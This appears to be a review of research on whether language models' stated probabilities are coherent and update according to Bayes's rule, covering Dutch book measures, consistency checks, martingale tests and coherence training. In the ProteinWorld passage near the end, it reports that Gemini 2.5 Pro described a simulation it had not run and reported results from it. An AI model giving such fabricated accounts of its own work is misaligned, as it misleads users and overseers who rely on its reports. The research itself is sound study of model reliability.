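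For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether an AI system reached a calibrated forecast by reasoning or by copying a good forecaster. Suppose a haulage company can avoid a $20,000 storm loss by delaying a delivery at a cost of $2,000. It should delay whenever the chance of a storm is above 10%, and it can use a calibrated forecast from either kind of system to decide. The company does need to know whether the forecasts will stay calibrated on new routes and in new seasons, and copying matters to it only because a system can't copy where there is no forecaster.

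## Testing whether stated probabilities fit together

A Brier score can't be calculated until the outcome is known, which can take years. But some errors in a set of forecasts can be found before then. If a model gives the Democratic and Republican candidates a 60% chance each of winning the same election, at least one of the numbers is too high, whoever wins. Several tests of AI systems check for these errors, building on a theorem by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti.

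### De Finetti's theorem

Treat each probability a model states as a price. If the model gives event $E_i$ the probability $p_i$, anyone may buy a bet from it that costs $b_i p_i$ and pays $b_i$ if $E_i$ happens, or sell it the same bet. A Dutch book is then a combination of these bets with a sure profit for the bettor. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, gives the theorem, which dates from 1937. For any finite set of events, these two conditions are equivalent:

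- no Dutch book exists against the stated probabilities;
- some probability function that obeys the axioms gives every event exactly its stated probability.

The second condition implies the first. If such a function exists, every bet has an expected profit of zero according to it, so no combination of bets can make a profit in all outcomes. To prove the converse, we can treat each possible forecast as a point in space. The coherent forecasts form a solid shape without dents, because any mixture of two coherent forecasts is also coherent. If the model's forecast lies outside that shape, a flat surface can separate it from the shape, and the direction perpendicular to that surface gives the stakes for a Dutch book.

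A tester can check both conditions without knowing what actually happens, because she only needs to know which combinations of events are possible. In the election example, she sells the model a bet on each candidate for 60 cents that pays $1 if that candidate wins. She collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

Because the conditions are equivalent, the test also detects every violation of the axioms in the answers collected. Simpler checks can miss some. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen, and a model gives each event and each negation a probability of 0.5. These answers pass a negation check, because the probabilities of each event and its negation sum to 1, but the probabilities of the three events sum to 1.5 when they should sum to 1.

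The theorem doesn't establish whether incoherence is irrational. The Dutch book argument adds the premise that a rational agent's credences would not commit it to a sure loss, and concludes that rational credences obey the probability axioms. One objection is that an agent can refuse to bet, and that losing money isn't a fault in a belief. A natural reply is that the loss matters only as a sign that the agent's values are inconsistent. A pair of bets, one on each of two exclusive events, pays exactly what a single bet on "either of them" pays, so an agent that prices the pair and the single bet differently has put two values on the same thing. This version suits language models better, since they can't collect a payment.

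### A guaranteed profit from three forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models about the next day's return on a stock, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. In one particularly incoherent case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The last number should be 0.7833, the sum of the first two. If the model's probabilities set the prices, a bettor can make a certain profit of $3.34 by buying a $100 bet on each narrow range and selling a $100 bet on the wide one.

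| Next day's return | Bet on −1 to 0 | Bet on 0 to 1 | Bet against −1 to 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | +$60.00 | −$38.33 | −$18.33 | +$3.34 |
| Between 0 and 1 | −$40.00 | +$61.67 | −$18.33 | +$3.34 |
| Anything else | −$40.00 | −$38.33 | +$81.67 | +$3.34 |

Larger stakes would bring a larger profit, so Andrews and Sarkar limit the total stake to 1. With one third on each bet, the guaranteed profit is 0.0334/3, or about 0.0111. Their measure of incoherence is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee under this limit:

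$$\ell(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \leq 1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i),$$

where $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. A computer can find this maximum quickly by linear programming.

The best Dutch book's guaranteed profit also measures how far the model's forecast is from the nearest coherent one. Suppose some coherent forecast $q$ differs from the model's by at most $d$ on every event. Under $q$, the bettor's expected profit is $\sum_i b_i(q_i - p_i)$, which can't exceed $d$ when the stakes total 1, so the guaranteed profit can't exceed $d$ either. Andrews and Sarkar use the minimax theorem to prove that the best Dutch book guarantees a profit equal to the smallest such $d$. In the example, raising the two lower probabilities by 0.0111 and reducing the highest by the same amount makes the forecast coherent.

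The measure depends on which events the tester asks about. Adding events can raise it but never lower it, so profits from different sets of questions aren't directly comparable.

### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date. They gave the models the previous 60 daily returns, usually without naming the company, and divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges. These ranges can form 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. Each question went to a separate session that did not include the model's other answers. The study covered 15 models and many variations of the prompt, for a total of 365,100 elicitations.

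OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, was the most coherent, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.0021. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding can't explain profits this large, because the models gave four decimal places and rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005. Mistral Small 3.2 had an average profit of 0.1994, so the nearest coherent forecast typically differed from at least one of its answers by about 20 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the models in between, so newer or more capable models were not always more coherent on this test.

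The Brier scores differed much less, ranging from 0.1966 to 0.2157. Daily returns are hard to predict, which leaves little room for skill. If returns followed a normal distribution centred on zero, a forecaster who gave each of the 14 events its long-run frequency would score about 0.205. Coherence separated the models far more clearly. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed reliably in guaranteed profit but only 32 in Brier score.

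Coherence fell when the questions had richer logical connections. Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks at once, including joint events such as both falling sharply, and this raised the profit by 0.0024. Adding questions could by itself account for some of the increase, so they also compared sets of equal size. Some sets included all four joint events whose probabilities must add up to the probability of a single event, while others spread the joint events around. The complete sets produced more incoherence, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

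The prompt variations were tested only on GPT-OSS-120B. Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range improved coherence, but instructing it to count the returns in each range itself and start from the results made coherence much worse. Adding a news headline about the company also made coherence worse. When the model answered all 14 questions in one reply, the incoherence almost vanished.

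Irrelevant remarks from the user also made the answers less coherent, in some cases increasing the profit tenfold. The worst was "my gut says the probability is around 70%", followed by an expression of optimism about the stock. "My phone battery is at 70%" and "I had coffee this morning" also had measurable effects. The incoherence isn't justified even if a user's optimism might be slight evidence that the stock will rise, because the same remark appeared with all 14 questions, and a model that took it as evidence should have shifted all its answers together. The remark about 70% may have pulled the probabilities of an event and its negation towards the same number.

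### Coherence as a guide to accuracy

Across the 15 models, the ranking by guaranteed profit nearly matched the ranking by Brier score (a rank correlation of 0.91). If this holds elsewhere, coherence could help identify good forecasters early. However, some of the models had training data from after the test period, which may have improved their Brier scores.

Researchers had pursued this idea before. Fluri and colleagues showed in 2023 that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 failed simple checks on one-sentence forecasts, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the approach to ten checks, including:

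- rewording a question should not change its probability;
- if $P$ implies $Q$, then $Q$ must be at least as probable as $P$;
- the probability of $P$ times the probability of $Q$ given $P$ must equal the probability of both.

They also scored violations by a bettor's guaranteed profit, but in a market where a price close to 0 or 1 is more costly to get wrong. For a claim with probability $a$ and its negation with probability $b$, the violation is

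$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\right).$$

Suppose a model gives a statement a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. The total misses 1 by 0.1, and the violation is about 0.010. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss by 0.1, but the violation is about 0.057. The larger value seems right, because a probability of 0.01 for the negation implies 0.99 for the statement, and the model gave it only 0.89.

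Paleka and colleagues tested 2024 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, on events after their training data ended. More consistent forecasters had better Brier scores on average. For some checks, such as the one on conditional probabilities, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was above 0.9, but other checks were nearly useless for predicting accuracy.

Making an incoherent forecast coherent can improve its score without making it accurate. Predd and colleagues proved in 2009 that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent one has a better Brier score in every possible outcome. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a geometric version in which the coherent forecast closest to the original always scores better. In the stock example, this correction reduces the sum of the three squared errors by 0.00037, whichever range the return falls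 in.

That gain is tiny and applies only to the three forecasts together. If the return falls between −1 and 0, the correction improves the forecast for that range but worsens the other two. Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusted a forecast to fit the model's answers to related questions. It did better on the checks they had adjusted for but not on others, and its forecasts were no more accurate.

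Disagreement between a model's answers can still be a useful warning. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether models obey the law of total probability,

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z),$$

where the cases $z$ are exclusive and cover every possibility. In one item, invented news sources with known track records report on whether a textile plant will close. The correct probability that one of them, the Gazette, is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, which gives 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 0.307. Potash asked for each of these probabilities separately and compared the model's direct answer for the plant with the answer its other numbers implied.

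Within each of seven models from 2026, the direct answer was less accurate when it differed more from the calculated value. Its average error was two to five times as large when the two disagreed strongly as when they agreed closely. Part of this is unavoidable, because two different values for the same probability can't both be right. But the disagreement doesn't show which value to trust. In these cases, the calculated value was more often closer to the truth for Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the direct answer was more often closer for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

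### One model, two kinds of incoherence

Some new systems return a probability directly, so it does not have to be extracted from text. One is TypeSafe's Jev, a typed-decision model from September 2026. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model from August 2026, with its reasoning mode switched off. They used 160 short texts, each of which fitted exactly one of three labels. For example, a hypothesis might follow from a premise, contradict it or do neither. For each label, they asked both models whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied.

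| System | Average distance of "is X" + "is not X" from 1 | Average of that sum minus 1 | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | +0.054 | 1 of 480 | 31 of 480 |
| Qwen, answer probability | 0.293 | −0.264 | 196 of 480 | 4 of 480 |
| Qwen, stated probability | 0.122 | +0.054 | 10 of 480 | 47 of 480 |

The two Qwen rows describe the same network reading the same texts, but their errors are in opposite directions. At least part of the incoherence must therefore come from how the researcher obtains the number, so a test that uses only one kind of probability can't establish that the model's underlying judgment, if it has one, is incoherent.

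Jev did best but wasn't coherent either. Repeating identical questions showed that random variation would account for a distance of only about 0.013. Its probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average. When Li and colleagues asked it to choose among the labels in a single question, the format guaranteed that the probabilities summed to 1, but they differed from the yes/no answers by 0.09 on average. A company that uses such a system should therefore not compare probabilities from one type of question with a threshold it set for another.

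### Training models to be coherent

Andrews proposes using the guaranteed profit from a Dutch book as a training penalty as well as a test. Developers would generate sets of related events, ask the model about each event, and adjust the model to reduce the largest such profit, without needing human ratings or known outcomes. He would also include several wordings of each question, so that different answers to the same question count as a violation. He recommends assigning the model one role for each set, such as a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that answers from different roles ought to agree. His paper contains no experiments.

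Dragonevskiy tried a version of this in a single-author preprint, mostly on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model from 2024. The penalty was the profit from two kinds of Dutch book, one exploiting inconsistent answers to a claim and its negation, and the other exploiting different answers to the same claim in a Russian yes/no format and an English true/false format. The first attempt greatly reduced the negation profits, but two of the four runs collapsed. In one kind of collapse, the model gave everything a probability of 0.5, and in the other it gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but had little to do with the truth.

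The fix was to add a Brier penalty on claims known to be true or false. The table compares the median profit from negations and the average profit from the two formats, on new material.

| Training | Negations | Two formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Right answers only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Right answers and Brier penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Right answers, Brier penalty and betting penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

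The Brier penalty alone explains some of the improvement on negations but none of the improvement across formats. The fully trained model was also slightly more accurate on new facts than the model trained only on right answers (84.8% against 83.2%). However, two of its ten runs failed the stability test set in advance, one of them narrowly. The results were worse with a 7-billion-parameter model, and one of four runs collapsed.

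The larger model looked almost perfectly coherent on the main measure before any training, largely because it gave nearly every claim a probability close to 0 or 1. A model that assigns 1 to a claim and 0 to its negation passes the negation check whether or not the claim is true. Dragonevskiy acknowledges that the apparent coherence of larger models may partly be overconfidence.

Developers might not need a betting penalty. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which training on the outcomes of forecasts reduced inconsistency, even though the reward didn't explicitly penalize it. One would expect this if the training improves accuracy, since perfectly accurate probabilities are also coherent.

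### Whether incoherent numbers can report coherent credences

People fail these tests too. They often judge "A and B" to be more likely than A alone, which is called the conjunction fallacy. But few psychologists conclude from this that people have no degrees of belief. Some think that people have coherent credences and make the errors when they turn those credences into numbers.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked whether this could be true of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models. They asked about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025, and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. Two of these sums were

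$$P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B),$$

$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B).$$

People's answers are close to zero on sums like the first, which has equal numbers of plus and minus terms, but too high on sums like the second, which has one more plus term than minus terms. The models showed the same pattern, though the larger ones were less incoherent.

One explanation is that a respondent draws $N$ samples from a coherent underlying probability $\theta$, by recalling past days, for instance, and then moves the result towards 0.5 because the sample is small. The average report is

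$$\frac{N}{N + 2\beta}\,\theta + \frac{\beta}{N + 2\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull. With $N = 8$ and $\beta = 1$, this is $0.8\theta + 0.1$. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.3 for rain, 0.2 for cold without rain, and 0.5 for rain or cold, which fit together. The reports will be 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, and the first two now add up to 0.60. The reports for rain and no rain, 0.34 and 0.66, still sum to 1. So a person or model can have coherent credences, pass a negation check and fail other checks.

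This pattern is suggestive but not conclusive because, as Zhu and Griffiths point out, anyone who always answered 0.5 would deviate in the same way. The results for Jev allow a further test, because exactly one of three labels applied to each text. Coherent probabilities must therefore average 1/3 for the single labels and 2/3 for their complements, and a pull towards 0.5 should raise the first average as much as it lowers the second. Jev's average was 0.047 too high for single labels and 0.043 too low for complements in the form "Y or Z", which is close to what such a pull would produce. But its average for complements in the form "not X" was 0.007 too high, when it should also have been too low. Qwen's answer probabilities were too low for all three kinds of question, so a pull towards 0.5 can't explain them.

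Averaging many answers would remove the errors if they were random. Andrews and Sarkar tried this with GPT-OSS-120B, and it helped only a little because 95% of the model's answers were identical on all five attempts. Potash asked some questions in three wordings, which made it possible to separate disagreements that depended on the wording from those that persisted. The results are in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

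| Model | Average disagreement | Persistent part (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |

The persistent part is averaged differently and over fewer questions, so it can exceed the figure beside it. GLM and Gemini were equally incoherent on average. GLM's errors are compatible with noisy reports of coherent probabilities, but rewording the questions left much of Gemini's error in place. A fixed distortion wouldn't explain Gemini's errors either, because they varied in direction and size from question to question. The intervals are wide, and since the models differ, one explanation may not fit them all.

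The best models did very well. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were within 1.5 percentage points of its calculated ones on average. But many of the questions supplied every number needed to work out the answer by arithmetic. Arithmetic could also explain GPT-OSS-120B's near-perfect result when it answered all 14 stock questions together. It may have consulted one underlying opinion, or written down a few numbers and calculated the rest. Agreement between answers in separate sessions is better evidence of a stable opinion, because the model can't copy from its earlier replies.

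Passing a coherence check proves little by itself. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, yet whose probabilities are perfectly coherent. A system would also pass all of Li and colleagues' checks if, without reading the text, it gave each label a probability of 1/3 and each label's complement 2/3.

When a system fails a coherence test, we learn more about the number it gave than about its beliefs. Dragonevskiy shows how a network could fail by doing what pre-training rewards. Suppose two authors write a body of text, and one always affirms a claim while the other always denies it. The first author writes 80% of the passages in a formal style and 20% of those in a casual style. A perfect predictor of this text will give "yes" a probability of 0.80 after a formal question and 0.20 after a casual one. Both are correct estimates of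 what comes next, but they are incoherent as credences in the claim, since a bettor who buys a bet on the claim at 0.20 and sells it at 0.80 makes 0.60 for certain. The mistake here is to treat an answer probability as a credence in the claim.

To show that a model has an irrational credence, researchers would need to find an error that doesn't depend on how one type of question is worded. For example, a person who really thinks there is a 75% chance of rain and a 30% chance of dry weather will tend to overpay for insurance against one or the other. If a model makes an error only when a question contains "not", and the error disappears when the model has to act on the same information, it is more likely that the model handles negated questions badly.

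## Testing whether AI systems update as Bayes's rule requires

A model's probabilities can be consistent with each other at one moment and still change incorrectly when evidence arrives. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.30 and then reads a report that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds on the claim should rise from 0.43 to 1.71, which is a probability of about 0.63. If the model raises its probability only to 0.50, it has updated too little. The shortfall is easiest to state in log odds, because the same evidence requires the same shift from any starting probability. Here the required shift is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the model's log odds rose by 0.85, about 61% of that.

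A tester can work out the required shift only if she knows the likelihood ratio. She can set it herself, in an invented problem, or get it from the model. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for studying sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user), gets it from the model. It collects the model's probability for a claim, its probabilities for the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false, and its probability for the claim given the evidence. Bayes's rule uses the first three numbers to predict the fourth. This tests only whether the four numbers are consistent, so a model can pass even if its probabilities for the evidence are absurd.

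A model can also pass a test of Bayesian updating because its numbers are extreme. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and a Claude model gave final probabilities close to those implied by their own earlier answers. But in one experiment, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, meaning the models had given the evidence a probability of 0 if the claim was false. Bayes's rule then requires a final probability of 1 whatever the prior was, so a model that ignored its prior could do as well as one that used it.

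### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, make the same comparison with answer probabilities. In one item, a short conversation about literature ends with "My favourite author is", and they compare the probabilities of "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as the next words. They then insert "I prefer reading social observers" before that sentence and compare the probabilities again. To get the likelihoods, they name the author first and measure the probability of "social observers" after "I prefer reading".

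For two candidates $c_1$ and $c_2$ and a piece of evidence $x$, this gives two shifts:

$$\Delta_{\text{expected}} = \ln\frac{p(x \mid c_1)}{p(x \mid c_2)}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{observed}} = \ln\frac{p(c_1 \mid x)}{p(c_2 \mid x)} - \ln\frac{p(c_1)}{p(c_2)}.$$

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed shifts. Imran and colleagues calculated it over 6,460 combinations of candidates, evidence and opening conversation, in ten categories. All the models they tested were base models released between 2019 and 2024. The table compares a small and a large model from each family. The slope is the observed shift per unit of expected shift, and would be 1 for a perfect Bayesian.

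| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.6 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.35 → 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12 | 0.51 → 0.68 | 0.34 → 0.40 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 → 10 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 → 8 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 0.38 → 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 → 15 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.39 → 0.48 |

Larger models did better, with a correlation of 0.906 between the coefficient and the logarithm of the number of parameters. The coefficient also rose with scores on four of six capability tests, including graduate-level science questions and difficult mathematics. The relationship was not statistically significant for the other two, one of which tests how well a model follows instructions. More training steps didn't clearly help.

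The coefficient does not measure the size of the updates. A model that always made 61% of the required shift would have a coefficient of 1 and a slope of 0.61. All the models Imran and colleagues tested had slopes below 0.61, so they appear to have under-updated badly. Random error in the expected shifts may explain some of this, because it would lower the slope even for a model that updated correctly. The slopes were lowest when the evidence was an improbable phrase, and the probabilities of such phrases may well contain more random error.

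Imran and colleagues chose a correlation because average error has a worse flaw. A model that gave every token the same probability would have zero error, because its expected and observed shifts would both be zero. They suspect that this kind of flaw explains why Fluri and colleagues found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. They also warn against extending their result to larger or post-trained models.

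### The martingale test

A Bayesian can't expect to change her mind in a particular direction. If she expected tomorrow's evidence to leave her less confident, she should be less confident already. Her present credence therefore equals the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how probable she thinks each piece of evidence $e$ is:

$$c(X) = \sum_e c(e)\,c(X \mid e).$$

Probability theorists call a quantity a martingale if its expected later value equals its current value. Suppose a pollster phones people in random order, and a system gives a probability of 0.60 that the next person will say "yes". After a "yes" it would give 0.70 for the person after that, and after a "no" it would give 0.40. Its expected later value is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.58. Because the order is random, the two people are equally likely to say "yes", so the system has given the same probability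 two values, 0.60 and 0.58. Moving to about 0.73 after a "yes" would fix this. Staying at 0.60 after either answer would also fix it, so passing the test doesn't show that a system learns from evidence.

Falck and colleagues applied the test to language models in 2024, using artificial tasks such as continuing a series of random numbers. The models failed, and the researchers concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, used a task closer to ordinary use. They told a model to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, adding each answer to the text before the next. The model received no outside information, so under Bayes's rule the average probability of each option should have stayed the same from one answer to the next.

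With Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, the averages drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when Kim and colleagues first asked the question five times in separate sessions and put those answers into the prompt. They also trained Llama and another small model, OLMo-3-7B, to match their early probabilities to their later ones, which reduced the drift further.

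Kim and colleagues treat the settled probabilities as the model's true belief, which it can't reach at once. This is hard to accept for the basic version of the procedure, because on a test of common sense, Llama's settled probabilities favoured the right option on only 50% of questions, compared with 78% when the model answered once in the usual way. Adding the five answers brought accuracy back to 78% but raised the calibration error from 0.13 to 0.20. After the special training, the error was 0.07. Probabilities can evidently become steadier but less well calibrated, and Kim and colleagues agree that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but doesn't guarantee calibration.

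*Martingale Score* (2025) turns the same idea into a measure of entrenchment. If a model that starts out favouring a claim usually favours it more after reasoning, its starting probability alone predicts the direction of its update, which should not happen with a Bayesian. But the formula averages over the evidence the agent expects, while a test on real questions averages over the evidence that turns up. Real evidence would keep moving a Bayesian with overconfident priors towards less extreme probabilities, so a predictable update can come from a bad prior as well as from bad updating.

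### Longer runs of evidence

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models up to 20 pieces of evidence, one after another. They first used 30 sets of forecasting questions to check whether the models' probabilities were coherent enough to be worth updating. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, the answers broke the rules of probability in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbass by the end of October 2026 and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. When they asked the questions in one conversation, Gemini's failures fell to 10% of the sets and Gemma 4 31B's to one set in 30.

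The high violation rates across conversations exaggerate the incoherence, because any difference counted as a violation, however small, and random sampling can produce differences by itself. At least one pair of "equivalent" questions wasn't equivalent, since a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Coherence is easier within one conversation, where the model has its earlier numbers in context, but this is the kind of coherence an updating test needs, because the prior, the evidence and the answer all appear together.

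The main experiments used two tasks. In one, a model played twenty questions to identify one of 40 animals. It kept a list of candidates and judged how well each fitted all the answers so far. To test whether the model was internally consistent, Filbry and colleagues compared these judgments with the ones they got by combining its own probabilities for each separate question, such as whether a penguin swims.

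The other task, ProteinWorld, has correct answers. The model receives a list of invented proteins, the prior probability of each, and the exact distributions of their invented attributes. It then sees experimental results and has to give a probability for each protein. Filbry and colleagues measure its error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\text{KL} = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the correct probability of protein $i$ and $q_i$ is the model's. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities agree, and it grows very large if the model nearly rules out a protein that is still a live possibility.

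In an example with four proteins and equal priors, Bayes's rule gives Xylocorein a probability of 0.967 and Nebulase 0.033 after one measurement, leaving almost nothing for the other two. With its reasoning mode off, Gemma 4 31B gave Xylocorein 0.643 and Nebulase 0.357, a divergence of 0.32. It correctly ranked Xylocorein first but made only about 17% of the required shift in log odds between Xylocorein and Nebulase. With reasoning on, it wrote out the calculation and got both probabilities right to three decimal places.

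In the full results, none of the five models tested without reasoning updated accurately on either task. They also chose which questions to ask or experiments to run, and they ended up giving the true answer, on average, at least 30 percentage points less probability than a Bayesian agent doing the same job. Reasoning brought the divergence on ProteinWorld close to zero for three 2026 models, two from the Gemma 4 family and one from Qwen3.6. Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian agent throughout. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off when the model ran out of space. The models often kept checking a correct result for thousands of tokens.

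Reasoning also helped in the game twenty questions, where Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. This comparison is less direct because Filbry and colleagues used answer probabilities for the models without reasoning and stated probabilities for those with it, so some of the improvement could come from the change in measurement. Most questions about animals also have a definite yes or no answer, so much of the task is ruling out candidates.

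A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the likelihoods, so the sensible method is to simulate the experiments many times. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this without help. The table gives its probabilities in one example under different conditions.

| Protein | Correct | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
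| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

When Gemini could only reason and not run code, it described a simulation it hadn't run and reported results from it. When the prompt ruled out simulation, it made rough approximations and assigned zero probability to two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being the right one. Because Bayes's rule multiplies the prior odds, no later evidence could have raised that probability above zero. When Gemini could write and run code, its answers were nearly correct.

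These results show that current models can carry out Bayesian inference when given the prior and the likelihoods. A person who can do the same calculation may still under-react to evidence about her own political opinions. ProteinWorld uses invented proteins so that a model has no existing opinions about them. It therefore tests calculation well, but it is a poor test of how a model's existing credences respond to new evidence.

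### Different kinds of evidence

Evidence outside the laboratory rarely comes with a likelihood ratio. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) added different kinds of passages to questions and recorded how GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o responded. A 2024 version of GPT-4o stated these probabilities on 200 science questions.

| Passage added to the question | Average stated probability | Accuracy |
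|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 73.0% |
| Supports the right answer | 0.986 | 91.5% |
| The same, plus sentences contradicting it | 0.977 | 90.5% |
| Reaches the right answer by guesswork or vague memory | 0.902 | 88.0% |
| Supports something false | 0.875 | 67.5% |
| Belongs to a different science question | 0.861 | 70.0% |

Good evidence raised the models' confidence, as it should. Irrelevant evidence lowered it, though it should have had no effect. This may be more reasonable than it looks, because a person who is given a passage as "evidence" and doesn't find her answer in it has some reason to doubt that answer. Passages from a different kind of test, which nobody would expect to contain the answer, changed the models' confidence less.

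With the guesswork passages, which produced the strangest result, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 15 points but its stated probability fell slightly. The rise in accuracy shows that it was using the hints. A model that treated a vague recollection as weak evidence would have become slightly more confident in the answer the recollection suggested.

These averages can't show whether the models followed Bayes's rule, which concerns the probability of one claim before and after the evidence. Each figure is the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave. If a false passage persuades a model to switch from "mitochondria" to "chloroplasts", and the model states 0.8 both times, its confidence in "mitochondria" may have fallen sharply while the recorded figure stays the same. A better experiment would record the probability of "mitochondria" both before and after the model reads the passage.

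Kim, Kim and Thorne also varied the strength of the evidence. Stated probabilities were higher when a passage cited a reputable source than when it cited an anonymous post. Answer frequencies generally changed in the same direction, but answer probabilities didn't do so reliably. Stronger evidence didn't always make the answers more accurate.

### Hidden choices that change during a conversation

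A credence should also stay the same when nothing relevant has happened. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested this with a version of the twenty-questions game that Shanahan and colleagues used to compare chatbots to improvising actors. The model secretly picks one of ten numbers, or one of ten other items such as animals, and another model asks yes/no questions. After every turn, the researchers copy the conversation and ask the model in the copy which item it picked, so their question never appears in the original game.

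GPT-4o named a different item from the turn before on 43% of turns when the items were numbers and on 23% when they were other things. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its number on every turn. Nearly all the models, which dated from 2024 and 2025, changed their choice at least once in every game. Most of them ran at temperature zero, so random sampling can't be the main cause. With reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its choice more often when the items were numbers, on 54% of turns instead of 38%, but less often when they were other things. The choice stayed fixed only when it was written in the conversation.

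This is strong evidence that the models had not picked anything, but weaker evidence that they update badly. A model that had not picked an item might still spread probability over the ten, and each "yes" or "no" it gave would then rule some of them out, sometimes including the most probable one. Bayes's rule allows a switch to another item in that case, but not a switch between two items that both fit every answer, because ruling out other items doesn't change the odds between those two.

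Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B to keep its probabilities close to those it gave on the first turn, which reduced the changes from 37% of turns to 14%. The model still changed at least once in 95% of games, and its answers contradicted one another in every game.

### Training on a Bayesian's guesses

If models don't update well, developers can train them on examples of good updating. Qiu and colleagues did this in a 2026 study and called the method Bayesian teaching. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user and then sees which flight the user preferred. It has to work out how much the user cares about price, duration, departure time and number of stops. A program that applies Bayes's rule exactly serves as the ideal assistant.

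Researchers trained one copy of a language model on the program's recommendations and another on the flights the user actually preferred. The program's recommendations are often wrong in early rounds, but each is the best guess from the evidence so far. The user's actual choice depends on tastes that nobody could have inferred yet, so a model trained on those choices is partly learning to reproduce lucky guesses.

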